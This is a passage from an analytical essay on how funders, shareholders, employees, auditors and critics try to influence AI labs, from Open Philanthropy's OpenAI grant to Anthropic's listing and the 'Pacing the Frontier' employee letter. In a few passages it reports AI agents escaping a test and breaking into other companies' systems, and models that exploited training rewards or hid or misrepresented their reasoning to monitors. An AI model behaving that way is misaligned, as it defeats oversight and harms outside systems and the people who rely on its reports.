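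Stanford has kept the requirement. After five years of running it, Waeiss, Huang and colleagues urged the National Science Foundation to promote similar reflection in its own grantmaking (*Response to NSF's Request for Information on Research Ethics*, 2024). That could spread the practice to many universities, but a company that funds research from its own revenue would not have to write a statement.

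### The pause in gain-of-function funding

In October 2014, the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible between them through the air. Scientists call this gain-of-function research. Flu researchers had ended their own voluntary pause the year before, and accidents at federal laboratories had since renewed officials' concern.

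The government had more control over some projects than others. It stopped work that it paid for under contract, but only asked researchers with existing grants to pause, according to guidance from the U.S. Government (2014). It encouraged researchers without federal money to join the pause. Agency heads could make exceptions for work that public health or national security urgently required. The pause affected 21 projects, and officials later exempted 10 of them, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*.

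Officials had expected to finish within a year, but the pause lasted more than three. It was due to end when the government adopted a new policy, whether or not anyone had shown the experiments were safe. In December 2017 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) lifted the pause and began sending the riskiest proposals to a panel at its parent department before funding them. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, objected that the policy did not explicitly require the benefits to outweigh the risks. Ron Fouchier, whose bird flu work had helped start the controversy, hoped to resubmit proposals the government had put on hold.

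The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch wanted the restrictions to cover privately funded experiments too. The government has since partly done this. In July 2026 it banned federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research," a category that includes creating mirror organisms. Scientists who fail to recognize and report such work can lose access to federal life-science funds for up to five years. Universities that receive federal money must also report relevant work that someone else pays for, so the government can use a grant to learn about and discourage research it does not fund. But the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) acknowledges that stopping all such work would take new legislation. Funding conditions would likewise miss most frontier AI research, because private companies pay for it.

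### Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, the foundation that later funded the early work on mirror life, gave OpenAI, then a non-profit, $30 million over three years. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, but the foundation proposed general support instead. The foundation's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. The foundation received no shares.

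Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) explains that the foundation expected most of the grant's benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI. The foundation thought that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups that worked only on reducing risk. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and argue for alignment research and the study of future policy problems.

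The foundation was glad that OpenAI had other sources of money, because a group that depends on one donor may be accountable to nobody else. But those other sources also meant that OpenAI could manage without the foundation's $10 million a year. According to one participant in the online discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, Sam Altman had offered the board seat casually and would not have minded if the foundation had declined it. In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, 33 times the foundation's entire grant.

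Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that if the money meant little to OpenAI, the lab must have wanted something else, most obviously the endorsement of a funder known for caring about safety. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. The foundation also disclosed close personal ties to OpenAI. Dario Amodei, then an OpenAI researcher, was one of the foundation's technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Such ties help a funder get a hearing but make it harder to judge a lab impartially.

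When Elon Musk left the board in 2018, Karnofsky became one of its four members. One commenter in the online discussion credited him with making room for safety concerns and encouraging the other leaders to spend time on them, but added that it is difficult to show what any one director achieved. A later board went much further and dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he was back within five days because most of the staff had threatened to leave.

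### Jaan Tallinn's investments

Jaan Tallinn, who made his fortune as a founding engineer of Skype, invested in AI companies because he considered the technology a threat. He wanted to "displace money that doesn't care," as he put it in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*. He also hoped to have a say in companies that might take too much risk, according to Labenz in *Pausing the AI Revolution?*. He joined DeepMind's board, and his fund ended up with about 1 percent of the company. In 2021 he led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic. He did not join its board but argued for giving a seat to Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who worked at Open Philanthropy.

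If a company could easily raise the same money from someone indifferent to safety, an investor worried about safety can take that person's place but can't demand much in return. The investor can demand a great deal from a company with no other source of money, but the investment then helps create a competitor that would not otherwise exist. Tallinn recognized this problem when he backed Anthropic. He thought it was great to have a company focused on safety, but also told Semafor that "this is proliferation."

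Critics have asked why someone afraid of AI would invest in it. Tallinn replies that they usually exaggerate how much his money sped it up. But he has conceded that the criticism is fair if worried investors tend to reason alike, because it might make a difference if they all refused to invest, even though one person's refusal would not.

By 2023 he believed that "Plan A failed." He was disappointed that Anthropic and other labs he had funded did not sign an open letter asking for a six-month pause. The Future of Life Institute, which he had co-founded, organized the letter. He still considered Anthropic far more careful than any other lab he had seen, but was no longer sure that anyone should be doing this work.

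Tallinn has less influence over Anthropic now. In a 2026 interview with the physicist Stephen Hsu, he said that each stakeholder had less say as the company grew, and that events moved too fast to follow from another city. He had no direct part in Anthropic's decision that year to delay the release of Mythos, its most capable model, though he welcomed it as a serious example of a lab restraining itself. If his money contributed to that decision, it was probably through his choice of whom to back in 2021, before the company had models that needed much restraint.

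### Shareholder votes and Anthropic's listing

Buying shares in a listed company is a cheaper way to be heard. Shareholders of American companies have long been able to put proposals to a vote at the annual meeting, though these usually ask for a report and the vote is usually advisory. In February 2024, a trade union federation's proposal that Apple report on its use of AI failed with about 37 percent of the vote. Apple had opposed it, but a board may prefer to publish something rather than risk a larger vote the next year.

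Shareholders have much less chance of passing a proposal where founders hold shares with extra votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta and Evan Spiegel at Snap, two examples given in The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. If founders with 51 percent of the votes oppose a proposal, it cannot pass. But if it receives 30 percent of the total, then 30 of the other 49 percent, or about three in five outside votes, supported it, and campaigners can publicize that figure.

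Anthropic adopted a similar structure before it listed its shares in November 2026. The listing and a private share sale left it with about $117 billion after costs, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). Its seven founders together hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). They also elect three of the seven directors, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members the company has tried to insulate from any financial interest in it, elects the other four. The board can contest the trust's choice for one of these four seats and let the employees decide, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026).

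Investors had slightly more formal power before the listing, when holders of one class of shares elected their own director (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). Now the founders and the trust together fill every seat.

The founders wanted the extra votes partly to protect themselves from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its public mission alongside shareholders' interests and have some protection from lawsuits when they do. Investors therefore can't easily force the company to abandon a pause or to start one. Amodei announced the six-week training delay eleven days after the listing, which fits the company's claim that it can put safety first, although a delay that short is a mild test of investors' patience.

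Some companies can influence Anthropic without votes. Google bought about $10 billion of its shares, and in exchange Anthropic gave up half of the $20 billion in further financing it could have requested from Google. Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers loans to help pay for it, bought about $1 billion. A supplier that withheld chips or credit could slow Anthropic down far more than any shareholder vote could. But suppliers earn more when a lab uses more computing power, so they are unlikely to do this for safety reasons.

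Anthropic has $117 billion in hand, so a funder who threatens to withhold money has little leverage over it for now, though that may change. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that Anthropic will spend its first years as a public company asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars. If it needs to sell more shares, investors who dislike a delay can offer less for them.

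### Founding a lab to set an example

Some people concluded that they would have more influence over AI if they built it themselves. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, had long worried about the dangers of machine intelligence. When Google bought the company, the founders secured a promise of an ethics board, and they later tried for years, without success, to get more independence from Google. Musk, who like Tallinn had invested early in DeepMind, helped start OpenAI in 2015, partly because he did not trust Google to control powerful AI. Amodei and several colleagues then left OpenAI to found Anthropic, in part because they thought OpenAI was not focused enough on safety, according to people who spoke to Semafor. Each lab founded out of concern about an existing one also added a competitor.

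Amodei calls his strategy a "Race to the Top." He wants to show that responsible practices are possible and then use competition to spread them. He denies that this means building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. Other companies can adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes. Rivals also copy responsible practices to compete for recruits, and sometimes customers or the press create similar pressure. Detailed public analysis of the risks should improve society's oversight. If all this works, he argues, Anthropic's existence lowers the danger from every other lab's models as well as its own.

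There is some evidence that a lab can influence its rivals by example. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable policies within eight months. But governments and outside evaluators were asking for such policies at the same time, so Anthropic's example was not the only influence. Its example had less effect when following it meant delaying a release. Tallinn told Semafor that Anthropic could have released Claude much earlier but held it back because of safety concerns. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and other companies hurried to catch up.

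Amodei admits "a real tension" in the strategy. A leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but by being ahead it also accelerates the whole field. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the approach despite many mistakes, and says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

Suppose a lab's example cuts the danger from AI by a fraction *s*, but the lab also speeds up AI development, which raises the danger by a fraction *a*. The danger is then (1 − *s*)(1 + *a*) times what it would have been without the lab, which is an improvement only if *a* is less than *s*/(1 − *s*). For example, a lab whose example cuts the danger by 20 percent reduces it overall only if the faster pace raises it by less than 25 percent. Nobody knows either number, and they are especially hard for the lab itself to estimate because its existence depends on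 the answer.

Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad bargain. He argues that Anthropic, by racing toward superintelligence in order to lead on safety, causes other companies to race on both, and he considers even Anthropic's own standard of safety "woefully inadequate." In the formula, he thinks *s* is small. He also points out, as Amodei concedes, that a company can set an example from second place. Suppose *s* and *a* are both 20 percent for a leader, while for a close follower *s* is 15 percent and *a* is 5 percent. The leader reduces the danger by 4 percent and the follower by about 11 percent, even though fewer companies copy the follower.

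Mowshowitz has a smaller doubt that a candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic may praise one of its practices even if it didn't affect their choice, which gives the companies they turned down a false idea of what recruits want. He still thinks the effect is usually good. To meet his main objection, a founder would have to accept being slightly behind competitors, and investors rarely fund that.

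### Paying people to work on safety

Funders can also pay for work on making AI safer instead of intervening in the dangerous project. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave about $710,000 to extend MATS, a program that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. It also gave $2.6 million over three years for computing power at the Berkeley lab of Jacob Steinhardt, whose writing on AI risk had been rated highly by machine-learning researchers. In 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund that offers grants of up to £1 million.

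These sums are large for a university but tiny for the industry. Tallinn told Hsu that the world now spends roughly $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure and training and less than $1 billion on safety, though he admitted that the second figure depends on what counts as safety spending.

| Payment | Amount | Time in which the industry spends as much |
|---|---|---|
| Extension of MATS | $0.7 million | 22 seconds |
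| Computing for Steinhardt's lab, three years | $2.6 million | 82 seconds |
| Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, three years | $30 million | 16 minutes |
| Anthropic's 2021 funding round | $124 million | 65 minutes |
| All safety work in a year, at most | $1 billion | 9 hours |
| Anthropic's proceeds from its listing | $117 billion | 43 days |

A philanthropist is unlikely to outbid the AI industry for its staff or make a lab dependent on grants. But safety research is often much cheaper than training a frontier model, and a doctoral student may choose a subject because a grant is available. The philanthropist can ask for work on a particular question and decline to renew the grant if the results are poor.

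The money may go to the wrong work. A grant gives academics another reason to relabel their existing research as safety work, as Hobbhahn saw them do. Real safety research can also speed up the industry. Researchers worried about alignment helped develop a way to train models on people's ratings of their answers, and OpenAI later used it to turn a language model into ChatGPT. A funder can reduce this risk by favoring tests for dangerous capabilities, and other work useful mainly for deciding whether to continue a project, over work that makes a model more pleasant to use.

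Labs also hire many of the people these programs train. Those researchers may make a lab more careful, but the funder no longer has any say in what they do. Tallinn, who began by supporting a few small research groups, now puts more of his effort into building public demand for regulation.

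## What employees can make a lab do

Anthropic can now turn down almost any investor, but it still needs people who know how to train a frontier model. Those people can refuse a task, leave for a competitor or tell outsiders what they have seen. In 2019 Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, advised researchers who disliked a company's plans to "vote with their feet." He said AI researchers were in short supply, so even individuals had a lot of power.

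### Why labs have to listen

*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) asks why people who worked in AI had won several disputes with their employers since 2013. It attributes their success to their scarce skills and shared culture. It uses a definition of bargaining power from labor economics, the ability to impose costs on the other side in a disagreement while avoiding or absorbing one's own.

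A dispute with employees could be very expensive for a technology company in 2020. Online services need constant maintenance, so managers could not wait out a dispute by selling from a stockpile. Replacements were hard to find, with estimates of the number of AI specialists worldwide ranging from about 22,000 to 300,000. Specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year, which also made it easier for them to quit. In a small British survey, 16 percent of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 percent of all technology workers.

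A worker with scarce skills acting alone can usually win only better terms for themselves. AI researchers could act together because they attended the same few conferences, read the same papers and broadly agreed about their responsibilities. They also understood the technology better than the executives and officials they wanted to influence. In April 2018, 50 researchers announced that they would not collaborate with any part of KAIST, a South Korean university, because one of its centers was working with an arms company. KAIST soon clarified that it would not develop autonomous weapons.

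Employees do not always use this power for safety. When OpenAI's staff forced Sam Altman's return as chief executive in November 2023, they defeated the board, the only body that could overrule him.

Belfield thought other conditions favored employers. Few technology workers belonged to unions, and secrecy agreements kept many from speaking even after they left. Belfield also wondered whether universities would eventually train enough specialists to end the shortage, and whether a much larger workforce would still share the same beliefs.

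### When AI writes most of the code

Belfield did not consider that the labs might build the replacements themselves. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models were writing more than 80 percent of its internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). How much power the staff have lost also depends on whether the AI needs people to direct it.

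Suppose 10 of a lab's 100 engineers leave in protest. If every engineer directs as much AI work as one person can manage, the lab loses 10 percent of its output, even if AI writes nearly all the code. If AI can do 80 percent of the work without any direction, only the other 20 percent depends on the engineers, and the lab loses 2 percent. Labs still compete for recruits, which suggests that they are closer to the first situation. But they are trying to automate AI research, which would bring them closer to the second.

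The labs have also grown. LinkedIn listed about 10,500 people at OpenAI and 5,600 at Anthropic in July 2026, and at companies of that size, most employees could quit individually without causing much trouble. The scarcity that Belfield described now applies mainly to a few hundred senior researchers. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, expects AI employees to lose their leverage over time and urges them to organize while they still have it. That seems right about the leverage that comes from their labor, but their inside knowledge may stay valuable for longer, since a legislator investigating a training run will still want to question someone who was there.

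Cohesion is harder to judge. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, thought that resistance among AI workers had weakened in recent years, citing signs that large companies were taking on more military work with fewer objections. In 2026 employees organized on a large scale again, but mostly to make requests their employers could accept.

### Recruits who explain a refusal

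People have the most bargaining power just before they take a job. Amodei tries to use that moment by asking recruits to tell the firms they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. He compares the effect on those firms to Adam Smith's invisible hand because many separate choices add up without coordination, which he thinks is why people underestimate it.

The evidence is his own account. He calls the practice "X" and names no company that responded, so nobody can check whether a competitor adopted it or only asked about it. Recruits may also not mean what they say, as Mowshowitz warned. Someone could test the claim by asking recruits in confidence why they chose a lab, then checking whether the labs they rejected changed their policies.

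Candidates who turn down a lab risk almost nothing by explaining why, because they don't work for the company they are criticizing. But they can only put pressure on practices they can see from outside. They may know whether a lab publishes its safety tests without knowing that it is about to start a reckless training run. Candidates could also bargain for themselves, for example by refusing to sign any contract that would stop them from criticizing the company later.

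### Military contracts

Employees have had their clearest successes in opposing particular contracts. In March 2018 Google's staff and the public learned that the company was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. In April, 3,000 employees signed a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel the work and promise that Google would never build technology for war. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI weapons. Belfield recounts that the company also dropped out of the bidding for a large Pentagon cloud-computing contract that October.

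Maven continued and grew, and Palantir, a data-analysis company that sells largely to governments and big businesses, became its main contractor. Belfield had pointed out that Google relies on ordinary people using its services, which makes it more sensitive to public opinion than Palantir. The protest therefore moved the work to a company that was harder to embarrass. In 2025 Google removed the promise about weapons from its principles.

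Google's employees won other disputes in the same period. They opposed Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, which Google later abandoned. In November 2018, 20,000 employees and contractors walked out for a day over sexual harassment, and the company stopped forcing full-time employees to settle such complaints in private arbitration. But two of the Dragonfly organizers warned that fighting one bad project after another was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole." Employees had to find out about each project, often from a leak, and start organizing again.

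In February 2026, the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. To keep another company from taking Anthropic's place, several hundred people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter called *We Will Not Be Divided*. They asked their leaders to stand with Anthropic and refuse the same demands, because the Pentagon's strategy depended on each company fearing that the others would give in.

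OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon almost immediately. Altman said it contained the same limits, but critics doubted that the wording guaranteed them, and OpenAI tightened the language on surveillance within days. By May both OpenAI and Google had agreed to supply AI for classified networks. The employees may have helped bring about the change in wording, but they did not get the joint refusal they wanted. Few of them had threatened to leave, so their employers risked much less by ignoring them than OpenAI's board had in 2023.

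### The request in *Pacing the Frontier*

The largest letter from AI employees, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), appeared on July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into other companies' systems. The signers wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that society might need "the option to buy time," but that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the U.S. government to support international work on technical and governance tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development."

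The statement's signers did not ask their employers to stop or do anything else. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the statement does not call on any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said they did not want a pause but wanted to be able to have one later.

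On the first day, 1,134 people signed the letter (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026). *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of that day's list, counts 867 who gave their names and 267 who stayed anonymous. The total reached 1,224 on July 29, 1,273 on July 30 (Le360, *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development*, 2026) and 1,324 by August 2 (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). About 86 percent of the 1,324 had signed by the end of the first day, so the organizers had done most of their persuading before the public saw the letter.

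Andrew Trask compared the signers at three companies that evening with the number of employees on LinkedIn, in figures that Mowshowitz reproduced:

| Company | Signers | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind and related Google staff | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares are rough, and they don't mean that everyone else disagreed, since many employees may not have heard of the letter before it came out. Senior people were much more likely to sign. Those who did included Amodei, several other Anthropic founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs his own lab, signed soon afterward. Mowshowitz noted the absence of Elon Musk's xAI, by then part of SpaceX.

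Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language. The letter is weak evidence of what employees can force a lab to do, because it was addressed to somebody else and put little pressure on a company that helped write it. The endorsement also didn't commit OpenAI to much. Willison noted that around the same time OpenAI signed a letter defending open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once people have downloaded them.

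The letter did show legislators and rival companies that concern about automated research was common among the people closest to it. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because he thought the letter would help make this concern common knowledge. An employee who has worried alone may find it easier to object to a project after seeing a thousand colleagues' names. Some signers' comments also expressed far more alarm than the letter itself. Geoff Penington of OpenAI said he used to wish it were easier to find big improvements in training, and now "kind of" wished it were harder.

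### Was it the wrong letter?

Some critics asked why the labs wanted Washington to stop work they could stop themselves. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, found merit in this criticism and in complaints about virtue signaling, naivety about China and regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules in their own favor.

The signers had partly answered the first complaint by pointing to competition, but competition doesn't explain why they asked nothing of their employers. Schulman wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Employees could also have asked for a conditional commitment to slow down if other labs verifiably did the same, so that none would have to slow down alone.

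Supporters replied to the concern about China that the letter calls for an international effort and that a US-China agreement would be enough to start with. Such an agreement would need ways to verify compliance, which are among the tools the signers wanted developed. The worry about regulatory capture is harder to assess because the letter proposes no rules. It will matter more once someone drafts them, especially if the companies that want to set the pace of frontier AI development also decide who may work on it.

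Nate Soares was glad the letter existed but thought it far too soft. He wrote that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2 to 20 percent chance of destroying civilization or a chance above 90 percent, and that the authorities would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed this way about its safety. He objected to the letter's opening, which says that a better future "is not guaranteed," and to its suggestion that security measures and oversight could contain machines that improve themselves. He would have written that society may need the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control.

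Mowshowitz liked Soares's wording but thought many people would not have signed the letter if it had said "stop". He defended the letter's vagueness about the danger as deliberate, since people could support preparing to slow down without agreeing on how bad things might get or whether it was time to do so. He also thought security and oversight would help somewhat, even if they were not enough. He mostly accepts the drawbacks of this compromise, which are that a reader can't tell whether a particular signer fears a few embarrassing security failures or human extinction, and that an executive can endorse the letter without accepting either view.

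One commenter on Mowshowitz's post argued that employees' letters work when they put pressure on management, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. The commenter expected the "Pacing the Frontier" letter to fail, much as physicists' letters against nuclear weapons had, because it tried to change the policy of a government unwilling to give up control over military technology. Another commenter, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, found such letters extremely useful because politicians know they lack expertise and need credible public signals before they act. A week after the letter was published, Congressman Josh Gottheimer cited it while calling for mandatory rules on AI, according to his office's *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). He went further than the signers had, which supports the second commenter's view, though one congressman's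 statement is a modest result.

### Resigning and staying

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who signed in July, had spent three years working on how to train AI models, first at OpenAI. He resigned in early September and announced it in a long social media post. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, quotes his view that "neither company is acting responsibly." He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were racing to be first because they believed no competitor would be as careful.

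Researchers had resigned from AI labs with similar warnings before, but this time two senior colleagues who were staying publicly supported much of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said there was a more than 10 percent chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade, and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He added that more senior employees were more concerned.

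If Marks is right, Anthropic's leaders were already convinced that AI was dangerous, but Coxon's resignation could still influence them through the public. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that attention to AI risk surged after his post and rose further when lab chief executives called for a slowdown. The labs' pauses that autumn also had other causes, including that summer's security incidents, so it is hard to say how much the resignation contributed. His colleagues' support probably made the resignation more effective, because it is harder for a company to dismiss the current leader of its alignment research as disgruntled than a former employee.

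Former employees and others who warned about AI also faced a backlash. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) describes social media accounts that accused them of taking part in a paid influence campaign. Johnston, who runs an AI watchdog group, argues that industry insiders and political groups promoted these attacks, but he acknowledges that well-funded groups also promote warnings about AI and deserve skepticism too. Employees considering a public resignation now have to expect strangers to investigate their motives.

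Resigning also has a less visible drawback for the people who remain. When Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on aligning superintelligent AI, left in May 2024, he said that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products." He went to Anthropic, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Many such moves would concentrate worried people in the lab that already listens to them and leave fewer elsewhere. The July signatures fit this pattern. Anthropic employees were about three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's and five times as likely as Google's. This isn't proof, because Anthropic's chief executive had signed and colleagues there may have passed the letter around more actively.

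### Staff who fear the unreleased models

By November 2026, employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether their companies should release their next models at all. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, because the models had proved very hard to contain or control in tests. Some models had learned to exploit the rewards used in training, and others hid their reasoning from the people monitoring them or gave a misleading version of it.

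Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. A third proposal was to keep future frontier models inside the labs and sell only narrower products based on them. That would reduce misuse by customers, but it would do little about a model that escapes during testing, as OpenAI's agents did in July. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The proposal would also leave a few companies with capabilities that nobody else could examine.

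Several employees feared that executives would put profit before safety, and some felt their leaders had lost touch with how severe the risks were. This is hard to reconcile with Marks's claim that senior people are the most concerned, unless he meant senior researchers, or unless executives are worried but carry on anyway. Two dozen anonymous sources can't show how common these views are among some 16,000 employees.

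OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had already delayed pretraining to improve security. Amodei announced the six-week delay six days later, so the article itself probably didn't cause it. Employees may have influenced the decision earlier, in private conversations. This could be the most important kind of influence staff have, but outsiders can't track it the way they can track petitions.

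### What it costs to object

Until May 2024, OpenAI's departing employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company. For some, the shares were worth more than everything else they owned, so the threat could silence even someone who would never work in AI again. After journalists exposed the practice, Altman apologized and OpenAI began releasing former employees from the promise.

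The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argued that, without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the labs to account, but confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns with only the companies that might be at fault. They asked the labs to give up agreements that forbid criticism about risks and to support a culture of open criticism, as The Hill reported. They also asked for an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, and protection for people who went public after every other route had failed.

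Six of the 13 (46 percent) did not give their names, compared with 24 percent of the first-day signers of *Pacing the Frontier*. The earlier group was tiny, but the difference makes sense because its members were criticizing their employers, while the later signers were making a request that two of the largest employers endorsed. It is more striking that 267 of the later signers wanted anonymity despite that endorsement.

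Employers can also dismiss people. In April 2024 Google fired dozens of employees after sit-ins against a cloud-computing contract with Israel, and kept the contract. The same month OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher who had sent board members a memo criticizing the company's security. He said the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI denied this and accused him of leaking information, and outsiders cannot easily settle such a dispute. Labs do not always retaliate. Hubinger was still Anthropic's alignment lead when he warned again, later in September, that development was becoming too fast to keep safe, though he was quoting the company's chief executive.

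Owning shares can keep employees quiet even when nobody threatens them. An employee whose savings are mostly in a lab's stock would lose money if the lab halted its main project, and resigning would usually mean giving up any unvested shares. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 may reduce this pressure on some of its staff, because people who can sell their shares on the open market depend less on the company's goodwill than employees of a private company, who often have to wait for it to arrange a sale.

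The law protects some employees who speak up. Ordinary whistleblower rules mostly cover reports of illegal conduct, and building a dangerous model may be legal. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has also prohibited frontier developers from punishing employees responsible for managing critical safety risks when they report a specific and substantial danger to the authorities or to a manager who can act on it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. An engineer outside the safety teams may not be protected, and the law does not cover disclosures to the press, so the people who spoke to Mills had to rely on her to keep their names secret.

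## Open letters, protests, audits and lawsuits

Most people who want a lab to change course don't work there, fund it or own its shares. They can still damage its reputation, which may make customers, recruits or investors hesitate. They can also make it easier for worried employees to speak up, since raising a danger that is already in the news looks less eccentric. If the lab ignores them, they can turn to legislators or go to court. Labs seldom explain why they changed a plan, so it is usually hard to tell whether any of this worked. The best-measured case is an audit of face-analysis software in 2017 and 2018.

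### Gender Shades

In May 2017 Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at MIT, tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Existing test sets contained few darker-skinned women, so she collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three programs did worst on darker-skinned women, misidentifying the gender of up to 35 percent of them.

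Buolamwini and her co-author, Timnit Gebru, borrowed a computer-security procedure in which a researcher reports a flaw privately and gives the company time to fix it before publishing. In December 2017 they sent each company the results with the company names removed. They published the study, *Gender Shades*, with the names in February 2018. IBM released a new version 66 days after the private notice, one day before Buolamwini and Gebru presented the paper at a conference. Microsoft and Megvii took just over six months to release theirs.

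*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 on the three named companies and added Amazon and Kairos. The gap in the table is the difference between a program's error rates on the groups it handled worst and best.

| Company | Named in 2018? | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
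| Megvii | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |

A weakness of this comparison is that nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they might have improved just as quickly from a worse start. This is unlikely for Amazon. The named companies cut their error on darker-skinned women by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's error on that group was 31.4 percent in 2018, so an equal improvement would put its 2017 error between 49 and 62 percent, which is about as bad as tossing a coin or worse. Kairos could have matched the smallest improvement, since that would put its 2017 error at about 40 percent.

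The audit also gave outsiders a way to check companies' claims about themselves. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5 percent on darker-skinned women after its update, but it had counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99 percent. Raji and Buolamwini counted every answer and got 17 percent.

This request was easy to grant. A more accurate program is a better product, so the companies gave up nothing by fixing it. Buolamwini had named three competitors, and none of them would have wanted to be the last with a biased program. Anyone could also pay to use the programs and repeat the test. A campaign to pause frontier AI has none of these advantages. A pause delays the product or makes it worse, the first lab to agree may fall behind its competitors, and outsiders can't buy access to a training run to check whether it has stopped.

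### Withdrawal from police sales

Many critics of face recognition wanted companies to stop selling it to the police. They opposed making it more accurate, because a program that recognizes everyone equally well is also a better tool for watching people. Amazon refused to end its police sales and publicly attacked Buolamwini's methods in 2019. A group of AI scholars, including a Turing Award winner, defended her work and asked the company to stop selling to the police. Civil rights groups and some Amazon employees had been asking for the same thing.

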